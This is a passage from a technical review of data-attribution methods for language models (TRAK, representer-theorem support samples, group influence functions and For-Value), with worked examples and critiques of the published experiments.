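They also deliberately change the curvature matrix by mixing in the queries' own gradients. Their queries follow fixed templates, such as a name followed by "is located in the following country", and without this correction the top results often just imitated the template. The correction suppressed the gradient directions tied to the template and raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365. The matrix in such a method partly serves to filter out unwanted similarity, so its effect on confident tokens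 is hard to predict from the formula alone.

### How accurate are TRAK's approximations?

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, calculate how much error each approximation adds. They define true influence as the change in the model's output on the query when training leaves out one example. They study two extreme cases, a query identical to the left-out example and a query unrelated to all the training data. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $B$ the length of the true parameter vector, which they expect to be much greater than 1. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the true influence is about $B^2/n$ for the identical query and at most about $B/n$ for the unrelated one.

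In both cases, replacing the log-odds with a straight line can cause an error as large as the influence itself. The values of the scores are therefore unreliable, and TRAK doesn't preserve the exact ranking of the training examples. But an identical example still gets a score of about $B^2/n$, so the large influences remain well separated from the small ones. The Newton step adds an error smaller than the influence by a factor of about $\sqrt n$.

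Random projection is riskier because it shrinks large scores more than small ones. Reducing $d$ parameters to $k$ numbers multiplies the score of an identical example by about $k/d$, but the scores of unrelated examples by only about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If the projection keeps one dimension in a hundred, the large scores become 100 times smaller and the small ones 10 times smaller. The two stay well separated only if $k$ is much larger than $d/B^2$.

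Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulated problem with three classes and 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of the influences on identical queries by the 95th percentile of those on unrelated queries. A ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influence and 1.49 after the straight-line approximation and the Newton step. It fell to 1.11 when the projection kept half the dimensions and to 0.42 when it kept a tenth. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

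These results may not carry over to language models. The main proofs require fewer parameters than training examples, while the model of Chang and colleagues has far more parameters than training passages. The projections used for language models also keep a far smaller share of the dimensions than any in the simulation. Engstrom and colleagues kept about 0.013%, and whether that is enough depends on $B$, which is unknown for a language model.

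The proofs also cover the full Newton formula, with $R$ and the leverage correction, not the simplified version that Park and colleagues recommend. They assume that the loss has some minimum curvature. Tong and colleagues show that cross-entropy meets their conditions in the setting they study. But its curvature in the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which goes to zero as $p$ approaches 1, so the guarantee is probably weakest for the most confident predictions.

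## Retraining GPT-2 without its well-predicted tokens

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction*, used retraining to test the contribution of whole classes of tokens to a model. They sorted a training set by prediction error, removed the tokens the model had predicted better, and trained again. They sorted by error because of a theorem about the output layer, which at first seems to justify weighting tokens by error.

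### The output layer as a sum of errors

Suppose training minimizes the average loss over $N$ target tokens plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the size of the output matrix $W$. At the minimum, the gradient is zero. Token $i$ adds $-e_i h_i^{\top}$ to the gradient of the summed loss, and the penalty adds $2\lambda W$ to the gradient of the whole objective. Setting the total to zero gives

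$$W = \frac{1}{2\lambda N}\sum_i e_i h_i^{\top}$$

So the output matrix is a sum over the training tokens, with each hidden state multiplied by its prediction error. This is a representer theorem, and Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved it for the last layer of any deep network. The logit of token $v$ at a query's hidden state $h_q$ splits up in the same way:

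$$w_v\cdot h_q = \frac{1}{2\lambda N}\sum_i e_{i,v}\,(h_i\cdot h_q)$$

Here $e_{i,v}$ is the entry for $v$ in the error on training token $i$. As in TRAK, the query's own error plays no part.

The entry is positive when $v$ was the right answer and negative when it was not. One of the image classifiers that Yeh and colleagues studied misclassified 12 of 181 test images of antelopes as deer. For all 12, the training images that counted most against "antelope" included the same four, which showed antelopes next to other animals and had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant". The model assigned some probability to "antelope" on these four images, and training on their labels pushed that probability down.

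The theorem requires logits that are linear in $W$, a penalty on $W$, and a gradient of exactly zero. A language model meets the first condition but usually not the other two. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a network's last layer has rarely reached a stationary point when training ends. AdamW shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so even a fully converged run would satisfy a different equation. Standard GPT-2 also uses $W$ as its input embedding matrix, which adds gradient terms that the theorem leaves out.

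Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem by refitting the last layer with a penalty until the gradient vanishes, using the original model's predictions as targets. On CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the sum then reproduced the original outputs almost perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues object that the refitted model is a different model, so its explanations may not apply to the original. The refit also changes the coefficients from the error on the true label to the gap between two models' probabilities. Li, Du and colleagues instead use the trained model's own errors. They chose the checkpoint with the best validation performance, which need not have a zero gradient, so the theorem motivates their method but may not hold exactly for their model.

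It also covers only the last layer. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that late layers overestimate influence because the updates from different examples largely cancel there, and recommends using the word-embedding layer instead. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) confirms that embeddings have the least cancellation, but proves that adding weights with a lot of cancellation can improve TracIn's scores.

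### Which tokens are support samples

Li, Du and colleagues call each target token, together with the text before it, a sample. It is a support sample for the vocabulary token $v$ if the error's entry for $v$ is at least 0.9 in size. This can happen in two ways:

- **Missed target:** $v$ was the right token, and the model gave it a probability of 0.1 or less.
- **False alarm:** $v$ was the wrong token, and the model gave it a probability of 0.9 or more.

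If the model gave "Annapolis" a probability of 0.95 in the earlier text that names Baltimore as the capital of Maryland, the sample is a missed target for "Baltimore" and a false alarm for "Annapolis". Every false alarm is also a missed target for the token that actually came next, because at most 0.1 of the probability is left for that token. The support samples are therefore all the tokens with $p \le 0.1$.

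They trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters from scratch on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with 2.37 million target tokens. Of these, 1.29 million (54%) were support samples, including 86% of verbs and 20% of punctuation. The overall share stayed between 47% and 54% in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same text, but fell with more training data. A well-trained model would have far fewer support samples. WikiText-2 is nearly 70,000 times smaller than the corpus that Chang and colleagues searched, and the model's test loss of 5.08 corresponds to a perplexity of about 161.

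The other 46% of tokens, the non-support samples, include everything with $p$ above 0.1, so a token with $p = 0.15$ is in the same group as one with $p = 0.99$. About 9% of all tokens, or a fifth of the non-support samples, had an error size between 0.8 and 0.9 and were poor predictions by most standards.

Li, Du and colleagues call being a support sample an intrinsic property because a small classifier could identify support samples with about 80% accuracy from an untrained model's gradients. Accuracy was 85% with the trained model's gradients, and always guessing "support" would give 54%. A classifier that learned only to tell commas from verbs would do fairly well, so much of this accuracy may come from the identity of the target token, which can already be inferred from an untrained model's gradient.

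### Subtracting the samples behind one token

If the output matrix is a sum, one can subtract terms from it and see what changes. The token "hens" had ten support samples, five missed targets and five false alarms. Li, Du and colleagues subtracted their terms from the output matrix without retraining:

| Subtracted samples | Loss on all training tokens | Loss where "hens" is the target |
|---|---|---|
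| None | 3.28 | 0.24 |
| All ten | 4.45 | 2.37 |
| Five missed targets | 3.35 | 16.73 |
| Five false alarms | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Random samples | 3.75 | 0.27 |

When retrained without the missed targets, the model almost never predicts "hens". When retrained without the false alarms, it predicts "hens" perfectly where it belongs, but the loss elsewhere rises by 1.47, presumably because it also predicts "hens" in many places where it doesn't belong. A second token, "ction", behaves the same way.

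The signs match the theorem's predictions, but the sizes are suspiciously large. Subtracting a handful of random samples out of 2.37 million raised the loss on the whole training set by 0.47, so the subtraction probably removes much more than those samples contributed. It also leaves all the other terms unchanged, whereas in real training the errors on the remaining tokens would change to compensate for the missing samples.

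### What happened when they retrained

Retraining avoids both problems. Li, Du and colleagues reduced the training set in three ways:

- **Hard removal** drops every non-support sample and keeps all 1.29 million support samples.
- **Random removal** drops the same number of samples without regard to error, which leaves 0.70 million support samples and about 0.59 million others.
- **Soft removal** draws samples with a probability that grows with their error. It keeps 0.87 million support samples and, if the total is the same, about 0.42 million others.

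In one set of runs they trained only the output layer, on top of hidden states from the original model. In the other they trained the whole model. The table shows the loss on ordinary test text:

| Training data | Output layer only | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 5.08 | 5.08 |
| Hard removal | 5.64 | 6.57 |
| Soft removal | 5.13 | 5.69 |
| Random removal | 5.18 | 5.47 |

Removing nearly half of the samples makes the output layer only slightly worse, by 0.10 if the removal is random and by 0.05 if it is soft. So for this layer a badly predicted token is slightly more useful than an average one, which agrees with the theorem. But removing all the well-predicted tokens makes the layer much worse.

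These runs start from hidden states that the original model learned from all the data, including the samples withheld from the new output layer. When the whole model is trained on the reduced set, random removal gives a lower loss than soft removal, and hard removal is far worse than either. The more of the well-predicted tokens a run keeps, the lower its loss. Li, Du and colleagues conclude that these tokens matter most for learning the hidden states. A 774-million-parameter model gave the same order in both columns. Its losses when the whole model was trained were 6.67 after hard removal, 5.77 after soft removal and 5.51 after random removal.

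Saturation helps explain the result, because the labels come from the end of training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked individual tokens on a task where each token had one right answer. A token's loss typically stayed high, fell within a short window and then stayed near zero, so the token contributed to the overall fall in loss mainly during that window. Removing non-support samples therefore removes the tokens that the model learned, along with the large gradients they produced early in training.

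*LightReasoner* (2025) cites a study in which training on only the small share of tokens where the model was most uncertain matched or beat training on all of them. That study trained models for reasoning, and such models normally already have good hidden states from pretraining. In that respect, its setting is closer to the runs that train only the output layer.

### Hard removal also distorts the data

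Hard removal keeps a continuation only if the model gave it a low probability, so it changes how often each continuation appears. The loss of 6.57 reflects both this change and what the model could no longer learn from the removed tokens.

Suppose the word "United" appears 100 times in a corpus, followed by "States" 85 times, "Kingdom" 9 times and "Airlines" 6 times, and the model's probabilities match these frequencies. "Kingdom" at 0.09 and "Airlines" at 0.06 are support samples, but "States" at 0.85 is not. Hard removal leaves 9 cases of "Kingdom", 6 of "Airlines" and none of "States" in the training set. A model that fits this set well gives "Kingdom" a probability of about 0.6 and "Airlines" about 0.4. If it still gives "States" 0.01, its average loss after "United" in ordinary text rises from 0.52 to about 4.0. The model has learned the wrong frequencies, though its hidden states may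 still be good. Random removal keeps the proportions the same on average.

The retrained models show signs of this. After whole-model training on the support samples alone, 2.36 million of the original 2.37 million samples had an error entry of at least 0.9. The retrained model predicted badly nearly every token that the original model had predicted well. The effect was milder in the output layer, where the number rose from 1.29 to 1.90 million. Li, Du and colleagues describe this rise as overfitting to the support samples, but a distorted training set would produce the same pattern.

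One result suggests that distorted token frequencies are not the only problem. On the original support samples, the model trained only on those samples had a loss of 6.43, while the model trained on a random selection had 6.17, although it had seen only about half of them. If wrong frequencies were the only problem, the model trained on the support samples should have had the lower loss on them. The comparison suggests that training on the better-predicted tokens helps the model with the harder ones. Li, Du and colleagues instead treat the two losses as almost the same and infer that non-support samples do little to help the model fit the support samples. The choice of checkpoint could also explain the gap. If they selected the retrained models by validation loss too, the run on support samples may have stopped before the model had fitted its own training data.

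Soft removal also distorts the frequencies, but less. Weighting each remaining sample by the inverse of its chance of being kept could correct this. Weighting cannot correct hard removal, because everything the model predicts reasonably well has zero chance of being kept. A more direct test of confident tokens would remove only those with $p$ above, say, 0.9 and compare the result with removing an equal number at random. This test would still need a correction for frequency.

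A token left out of the loss still serves as context for later targets, so none of the runs removes a token completely. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated the two roles by replacing 10% of tokens with wrong ones, either only as targets or only as context. The replacements were either random or words to which a small language model assigned high probability at that point. The likely words did less damage than random ones as targets, but more as context. Leaving the likely replacements out of the loss did not reduce the damage, even when their exact positions were known. Li, Du and colleagues' experiment tests only a token's role as a target, which is the role the error weight concerns.

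### The layer analysis

Li, Du and colleagues give a second piece of evidence for the claim about hidden states. They trained a new output layer on the hidden states from each layer of the trained model and counted the non-support samples. The count is low and fairly stable in the first half of the network, jumps between the fifth and sixth layers, and grows quickly after that. Many punctuation marks become non-support samples at the sixth layer, and some numbers become non-support samples as early as the first.

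They conclude that non-support samples play a role in learning representations, but the counts show only that later hidden states predict more tokens well, which one would expect of any network whose layers build on each other. A token that is easy at layer 12 and hard at layer 5 would be a support sample for an output layer at layer 5, but the model never had an output layer there during training. The counts don't reveal which tokens' gradients shaped the layers. The difference between the two columns of the retraining table is better evidence for the claim, though the reservations about distorted data still apply.

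### How small errors add up

The representer theorem shows why confident tokens can't be negligible as a group. If all prediction errors were zero, the sum and therefore the output matrix would be zero too. The model would then give every token the same probability, which contradicts the assumption that it predicts well. At a regularized optimum, some error always remains, and it keeps the penalty from shrinking the weights further.

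A logistic regression with one weight $w$ makes this concrete. Let every training example be the same, with input 1 and a positive label, so that $p = \sigma(w)$. Training minimizes the summed loss over $n$ copies plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$n\,(1-p) = 0.1\,w$$

The weight is ten times the sum of the error sizes. Solving the equation for one copy and for a hundred gives:

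| | 1 copy | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.63 | 5.25 |
| Target probability | 0.84 | 0.995 |
| Error size of each copy | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| Sum of the error sizes | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Fall in the weight after removing one copy | 1.63 | 0.0085 |
| Fall in the weight after removing all copies | 1.63 | 5.25 |

With a hundred copies, each error is about 30 times smaller than with one, and removing a single copy changes almost nothing. Removing all hundred returns the weight to 0 and the probability to 0.5. None of these examples comes near the 0.9 threshold for a support sample, but together they produce the entire weight.

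Suppose the query is the same example again. The gradient dot product between the query and the lone copy is $0.16^2$, or about 0.027. With a hundred copies, the dot products sum to 0.0028. The total score is a tenth as large, even though the group has more than three times the effect on the weight.

WikiText-2 contains a similar case with the token "etts", which ends several proper names. It is a support sample in "Burnetts" and "Corbetts", which appear once each. "Plunketts" appears 68 times, and its "etts" is a non-support sample in the example that Li, Du and colleagues print. The model has learned the name, so each appearance has a smaller error. This would also explain why recall falls as more documents repeat a fact in the benchmark of Yu and colleagues.

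The influence function also underestimates the effect of removing such a group. It predicts that removing one of the hundred copies will lower the weight by 0.0084, which is nearly exact. The hundred predictions add up to a fall of 0.84, while the actual fall is 5.25, because each prediction assumes that the other 99 copies are still there, keeping the weight high. The relative error is even larger for the query's loss, where the predictions add up to a rise of 0.0044 and the actual rise is 0.69.

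Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived the correction for removing $m$ copies of one example. To a good approximation, the effect on a query's logit is the sum of the individual influences divided by

$$1 - m\,p(1-p)\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x$$

where $H$ includes the penalty. In the example, the subtracted term is 0.84, so the divisor is 0.16 and the corrected value is 5.25. The correction is large when the removed examples supplied most of the curvature in their direction, or in other words when few similar examples remain. For adding examples, the bias is reversed. Starting from no data, the influence function predicts that each new copy raises the weight by 5, so a hundred copies would raise it by 500.

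Koh and colleagues tested summed influences on real data by building 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets, many made up of similar examples, and retraining a logistic regression without each group. The summed influences usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, but their rank correlation with it was between 0.89 and 0.99. They also constructed cases where this correlation does not hold, even when each group consists of copies of a single example. A high correlation is therefore not guaranteed for a language model, whose training data may contain thousands of near-copies of one fact and only one copy of another.

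*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples in a group. For logistic regression, the term is the product of the two examples' prediction errors and a similarity between their inputs, so it is tiny when the model predicts both confidently. With the hundred copies, it raises the estimate for the query's loss only from 0.0044 to 0.0063. The term helps more in less extreme cases, improving the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67 in six tests on groups of similar examples.

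The pairwise term also helped in choosing training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. Selecting the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, lower than the 63.0 from random selection. High-scoring examples tend to resemble each other, so a second one adds little to the first. Including the pairwise term raised the average to 66.9.

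A slower remedy is to recompute the scores as examples are removed. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that picking the examples with the highest individual influence can fail to find the most influential group, even in linear regression. They also show that removing examples step by step and updating the scores partly solves the problem. In the example with identical copies, each removal makes the remaining errors larger. By the time one copy is left, its error size has grown from 0.005 to 0.16, and removing it lowers the weight by 1.63. For a language model, each update would require at least some further training.

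Another way to treat the copies fairly is to divide the whole effect among them. The representer theorem gives each of the hundred copies a hundredth of the weight, or 0.052. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the Shapley value as an example's average effect when it joins random subsets of the data. It gives the same share here because the copies are interchangeable and the shares must add up to the total. Both values are about six times the effect of removing one copy, because they measure how much of the model a text accounts for rather than what the model would lose without it. But an exact Shapley value can require training up to $2^n$ models, and the representer share is exact only for an output layer that meets the theorem's conditions.

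## For-Value: scoring data from hidden states and prediction errors alone

The gradient of a language model's output layer is a product of the hidden state and the prediction error, both of which can be computed in one forward pass. In *For-Value*, Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this gradient alone to score fine-tuning data. The score does well in their experiments, and they credit this partly to the error weight, which makes tokens count less when the model already predicts them with confidence. But the comparison they offer to support this explanation removes much more than the error weight, so it doesn't isolate the weight's effect.

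### A sum over pairs of tokens

For-Value compares a training example with a query, and each consists of a prompt and an answer. Deng and colleagues define the value of the training example as the rate at which training on it raises the log-probability of the query's answer. This is the question about a single small step that also leads to the gradient dot product. Their theorem gives the value as

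$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha_{k,k'}\,(h_k\cdot h_{k'}), \qquad \alpha_{k,k'} = e_k\cdot e_{k'}$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens of the query's answer and $k'$ over the tokens of the training answer. Each term is the final layer's dot product for one pair of tokens. Prompt tokens affect the hidden states but have no terms of their own.

Two answers of 200 tokens each make 40,000 token pairs. Summing the matrices $e_k h_k^{\top}$ within each answer and then taking a single inner product of the two sums avoids processing each pair separately.

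For-Value sums the score over tokens without dividing by the number of tokens or the gradient norm, so a long answer has more chances to score high than a short one. With several queries, For-Value averages their scores, so the queries that the model predicts worst tend to count most.

### Why the rest of the network drops out of the theorem

A training step changes every layer, so the output layer's gradient should account for only part of the effect. The theorem removes the other layers with the unconstrained features assumption, which treats each hidden state as a free vector that training can adjust directly. The rationale is that a large pretrained network is flexible enough to produce almost any hidden state for any context.

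Under this assumption, the model's parameters are the output matrix, which all contexts share, and a separate vector for each context. A gradient step on a training example changes the output matrix and the vectors of that example's contexts. If the query has a different prompt, its contexts are different too, so their vectors don't change and the training example can affect the query only through the output matrix.

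In a real model, the same layers compute all the hidden states, so a training step on one text also shifts the hidden states of similar texts. Much of what a model learns in fine-tuning presumably spreads this way, but the assumption that hidden states are separate rules this out. In *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the output layer's squared gradient length in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model was up to 27.8 times that of an average transformer layer. Even so, they put the output layer's share of the total at only about 30% for typical large models.

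The theorem also does not cover fine-tuning that leaves the output matrix frozen. LoRA, a common way to save memory, trains small added matrices and freezes the original parameters. When Deng and colleagues fine-tune vision-language models for the competing methods, they attach LoRA only to attention matrices, so the effect that the theorem describes would be zero. They do train all parameters when they test For-Value's selections, but the case for the score still depends more on those tests than on the proof.

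### One forward pass and a small vocabulary

Methods that use gradients from inner layers have to run backpropagation separately for each training example to compute those gradients. For-Value skips backpropagation and can process examples in large batches.

The remaining obstacle is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it would hold 411 million numbers per example. Deng and colleagues keep only the rows for tokens that occur in the current batch or in the query, usually fewer than 2,000. Each row is as long as OLMo's hidden state, 4,096 numbers, so about 8 million numbers remain.

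Prediction errors are concentrated on few tokens, so dropping most of the vocabulary loses little of the error. Ran and colleagues kept the target and the 128 most probable tokens at each position. These made up 0.24% of the vocabulary and held 85.6% of the probability, but they accounted for 99.6% of the error's squared length, because squaring shrinks small entries relative to large ones.

Their selection differs slightly from For-Value's, which keeps tokens because they occur in the texts. If the model strongly expects a word that occurs in none of the texts, For-Value loses that part of the error. For-Value's selection also makes an example's score depend slightly on which other examples share its batch, although the method ranks examples from all batches in one list.

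For-Value is much faster than HyperINF, an approximate influence function for models fine-tuned with LoRA. On tasks with about a thousand training examples, For-Value took at most a few hundred seconds for models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues estimated that HyperINF would need about six hours for a 32-billion-parameter model, extrapolating from a tenth of the queries.

### What α does to three training tokens

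Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a query whose target is the first of them, with $p = 0.5$ and the rest split evenly. Its prediction error is (0.5, −0.25, −0.25). Now compare three training tokens:

- **Same target, $p = 0.6$.** The error is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1), and $\alpha = 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.30$.
- **Same target, $p = 0.98$.** The error is (0.02, −0.015, −0.005), a twentieth of the one above in every entry, so $\alpha = 0.015$.
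- **Different target, $p = 0.6$.** The error is (−0.3, 0.4, −0.1), and $\alpha = -0.15 - 0.10 + 0.025 = -0.225$.

If the hidden states are equally similar in all three cases, the confidently predicted token adds a twentieth as much to its text's score as the uncertain one with the same target. The token with the other target lowers its text's score.

α can be positive even when the two targets differ. Suppose the query's error is (0.5, 0, −0.5) and the training token's is (0, 0.5, −0.5). Then α is 0.25, because in both places the model wrongly assigns a probability of 0.5 to the third token. Training on one text lowers that token's probability in the other.

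The score handles synonyms badly. Suppose two contexts both give "big" a probability of 0.5, "large" 0.4 and a third word 0.1. If the query continues with "big" and the training text with "large", α is −0.48. This is correct for the output layer, where raising the probability of "large" lowers that of "big". But someone looking for texts that taught the model the meaning would want texts with either word. Ran and colleagues used a score of the same form to compare the sentence "The cat is sleeping on the blanket" with seven candidates. A paraphrase about a feline dozing on a coverlet ranked sixth, behind a text about cat food and blanket orders.

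### Does the score find useful data?

Deng and colleagues first test whether For-Value ranks training examples of the same kind as the query above the others. One dataset has ten classes of sentence transformation, such as reversing the word order or replacing vowels with asterisks. Each class has 90 training examples and 10 queries. Recall is the share of the top-ranked training examples that come from the query's class, so random ranking would score about 0.10. A second dataset has ten types of math problem.

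The baselines are a plain gradient dot product, two approximate influence functions (HyperINF and DataInf), and a similarity between hidden states that ignores the prediction error.

| Score | Transformations, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Math with reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Transformations, Llama-2-13B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.370 | 0.524 | 0.985 |
| DataInf | 0.826 | 0.892 | 0.997 |
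| HyperINF | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Hidden states only | 0.148 | 0.198 | 0.563 |
| For-Value | 0.989 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

A score can do well on this test by distinguishing tasks, which is easier than measuring influence because answers from one class often share unusual tokens, like the asterisks in "S\*nr\*s\*s". Nobody retrained a model without the top examples to check their influence.

Deng and colleagues take the gap between For-Value and the gradient dot product as evidence that the last layer is enough. But For-Value used the pretrained model, whereas the dot product used a model already fine-tuned on these examples, when many of the errors would have been small. This saturation could explain part of the gap. Deng and colleagues did give the competing methods an advantage by choosing, for each method, the checkpoint where it did best on the test queries. Results varied a lot between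 checkpoints, and validation loss didn't predict which checkpoint would do well.

The tests of data selection are closer to practical use. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B trained for one epoch on all 7,470 problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and then for four more epochs on the top-ranked 5%. In the second, the training set was 5,000 medical questions with reasoned answers. Deng and colleagues had corrupted 40% of them by deleting words or inserting "foo", "bar" and "baz", and they used 5,000 clean examples as queries. All figures are percentages:

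| Selection by | GSM8K accuracy, top 5% | Medical accuracy, top 5% | Medical accuracy, top 10% | Clean examples among the medical top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 41.8 | 55.97 | 58.66 | 48.2 |
| DataInf | 42.0 | 57.13 | 58.92 | 33.2 |
| HyperINF | 42.8 | 56.29 | 60.28 | 15.1 |
| For-Value | 48.3 | 60.31 | 62.35 | 84.4 |

On GSM8K, For-Value scored 48.3, compared with 47.8 for training on the full dataset, a difference of about seven of the 1,319 test problems. More importantly, those test problems and their solutions were also the queries, so For-Value chose the training examples that best matched the test. The other methods had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is fair, but 48.3 is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on new problems. The comparison also doesn't include a randomly selected 5% of the data as a baseline, so it is unclear how much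 any of the selections helped.

The medical test used separate questions for evaluation. The original model scored 59.82 before further training. Training on the 5% of the data that For-Value selected raised the score by half a point, and training on its 10% raised it by two and a half, while most of the other selections made the model worse. For-Value took 0.8 hours to score the data, compared with 2.0 to 5.3 hours for the other methods.

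A nonsense word has a large prediction error, which increases the size of α, but α can be negative, so the error doesn't necessarily raise a corrupted text's For-Value score. Suppose the model expects "sodium" with a probability of 0.8 where a corrupted text has "foo". The error is about 1 at "foo" and −0.8 at "sodium". Clean queries don't contain "foo" and the model hardly expects it in them, so their error at "foo" is close to zero and the product there adds almost nothing to α. If a query's target is "sodium" with an error of 0.5, α is about −0.4, which counts against the corrupted text.

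That can't be the whole explanation, because gradient dot products in other layers depend on the same errors, yet the plain dot product chose fewer clean examples than random selection would (48% against 60%). The share of clean examples also doesn't predict accuracy well. Only 15% of HyperINF's top tenth was clean, but HyperINF still produced a better model than the plain dot product or DataInf did.

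The results on medical images were closer. With fine-tuning on 10% of the data, average accuracy across six benchmarks was 52.23 for For-Value and 51.60 for HyperINF. With 20%, HyperINF was ahead, 53.04 to 52.67.

### Setting α to 1 removes more than the weight

To test what the prediction errors contribute, Deng and colleagues set every α to 1, which reduces the score to the dot product of the two answers' summed hidden states. They treat this score as equivalent to the "hidden states only" row. Recall on sentence transformations drops from 0.989 to 0.148. They conclude that α matters and describe it as a weight on tokens, "down-weighting tokens that are already confidently predicted".

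The first part of the conclusion follows, but the second doesn't. An inner product is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$\alpha_{k,k'} = \lVert e_k\rVert\,\lVert e_{k'}\rVert\,\cos(e_k, e_{k'})$$

The lengths act as the confidence weight, because an error's length closely tracks its error size. The cosine depends on which token was the target and which other tokens the model gave probability to, and it determines the sign of α. Setting α to 1 removes both the lengths and the cosine.

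For the three training tokens above, one can also remove them separately:

| Training token | α | Cosine only | Lengths only | α set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same target, $p = 0.6$ | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Same target, $p = 0.98$ | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Different target, $p = 0.6$ | −0.225 | −0.72 | 0.31 | 1 |

Deng and colleagues compared the α column with the last column. They didn't test the difference between α and the cosine, which is the difference that the claim about confident tokens concerns.

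The For-Value experiment with mislabeled photos shows how much the cosine might matter. The training set has 400 photos of cats and 400 of dogs, each labeled "It is a cat" or "It is a dog", and half of the labels are wrong. When the query is a dog, a good score ranks correctly labeled dogs first. The model computes the hidden state for predicting the label before it sees the label, so that state is the same whether a dog is labeled a dog or a cat. With α at 1, the label makes no difference at this position.

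The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right example outranks a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that separated cats from dogs perfectly but ignored the labels would reach 0.83. In a 3-billion-parameter model, hidden states alone reached 0.741 and For-Value reached 0.885. In an 11-billion-parameter model, they reached 0.933 and 0.995. Since 0.933 is above 0.83, the hidden-state score in the larger model must have used information about the label, taken from positions after it.

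Without the errors, the score also loses the ability to match words. If all hidden states were identical, For-Value would still compare the answers' summed errors, and a summed error shows which tokens an answer uses more often than the model expected. With α at 1, the score in this case would depend only on the number of tokens, so longer answers would score higher. If real hidden states have a large part in common, this could be one reason why ignoring the errors works barely better than chance on the small Qwen model.

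### Keeping the direction and dropping the length

A direct test of the claim would compute all four of the table's columns from the same forward pass. If down-weighting confident tokens is what helps, α should beat the cosine. Using the lengths alone should also beat setting α to 1, though probably not by much, since the lengths would score a misleading training token as highly as a helpful one. Retraining without the top-ranked examples would be a better way to evaluate the scores than class membership, which favors any score that matches target tokens.

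There is a reasonable argument for keeping the weight, so the outcome isn't obvious. The prediction errors of two tokens with the same target always have a cosine of at least 0.5, because the target's entry makes up at least half of each error's squared length and the remaining entries can only add to the match. With the lengths removed, every "of" in a training answer would match every "of" in the query, however predictable both were. The lengths suppress such matches, much as BM25 gives common words less weight. But they also suppress matches on "Warsaw" once the model can predict it as Marie Curie's birthplace.

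RISE, Ran and colleagues' method, comes close to the cosine column. It compresses each token's error and hidden state into short vectors and scales each vector to length 1 before multiplying them, so a confident token counts as much as any other. A second comparison passes the errors back through the output matrix so that related words can match. Adding this comparison moved the dozing feline example from sixth place to fourth.

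RISE outperforms hidden states alone. In one test, Ran and colleagues searched 5,000 instruction examples for the 438 that contained the trigger word "howdy!". With Pythia-1B, the area under the precision–recall curve for the top 100 results, where 1 is perfect, was 0.709 for the cosine between final hidden states and 0.967 for RISE. They also fine-tuned the model on 128 random halves of a set of 2,000 texts, with three random seeds each, and checked how well the scores predicted the results. The correlation was 0.146 for hidden states and 0.204 for RISE. So a score can improve substantially on hidden states without giving confident tokens less weight.

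Whether the weight would have improved RISE further is harder to say. Ran and colleagues compared it with a compressed version of the ordinary output-layer gradient, which keeps the lengths. For the top 50 results, the scores were:

| Task | Output-layer gradient | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the trigger word | 0.890 | 0.939 |
| Separating medical from financial text | 0.992 | 0.981 |
| Separating good text from junk | 0.724 | 0.829 |

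RISE did better on two of the three tasks, but its second comparison could explain that. On the medical task, the second comparison alone outperformed the first alone for most models. In the closest published test of length against direction, Yu and colleagues divide each token's gradient by the size of its error, leaving the gradient's direction unchanged.

### The moment at which For-Value measures the error

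The theorem holds at any point in training, using the errors and hidden states from that point. Deng and colleagues apply it to the pretrained model, before fine-tuning. This avoids most of the saturation problem for new material. A token with a small error at this stage is one the model could already predict, so it makes sense to give it little credit when choosing fine-tuning data. But if many examples state the same new fact, each gets full credit, because For-Value scores examples one at a time.

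The experiments don't all compute scores at the stage of training that the theory assumes. On GSM8K, For-Value scored the problems after the model had trained on the whole dataset for an epoch, so the prediction errors reflected what the model had not yet learned from each problem. For the medical images, it used the original pretrained model. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an example's value may change during training and leave tracking those changes to future work.

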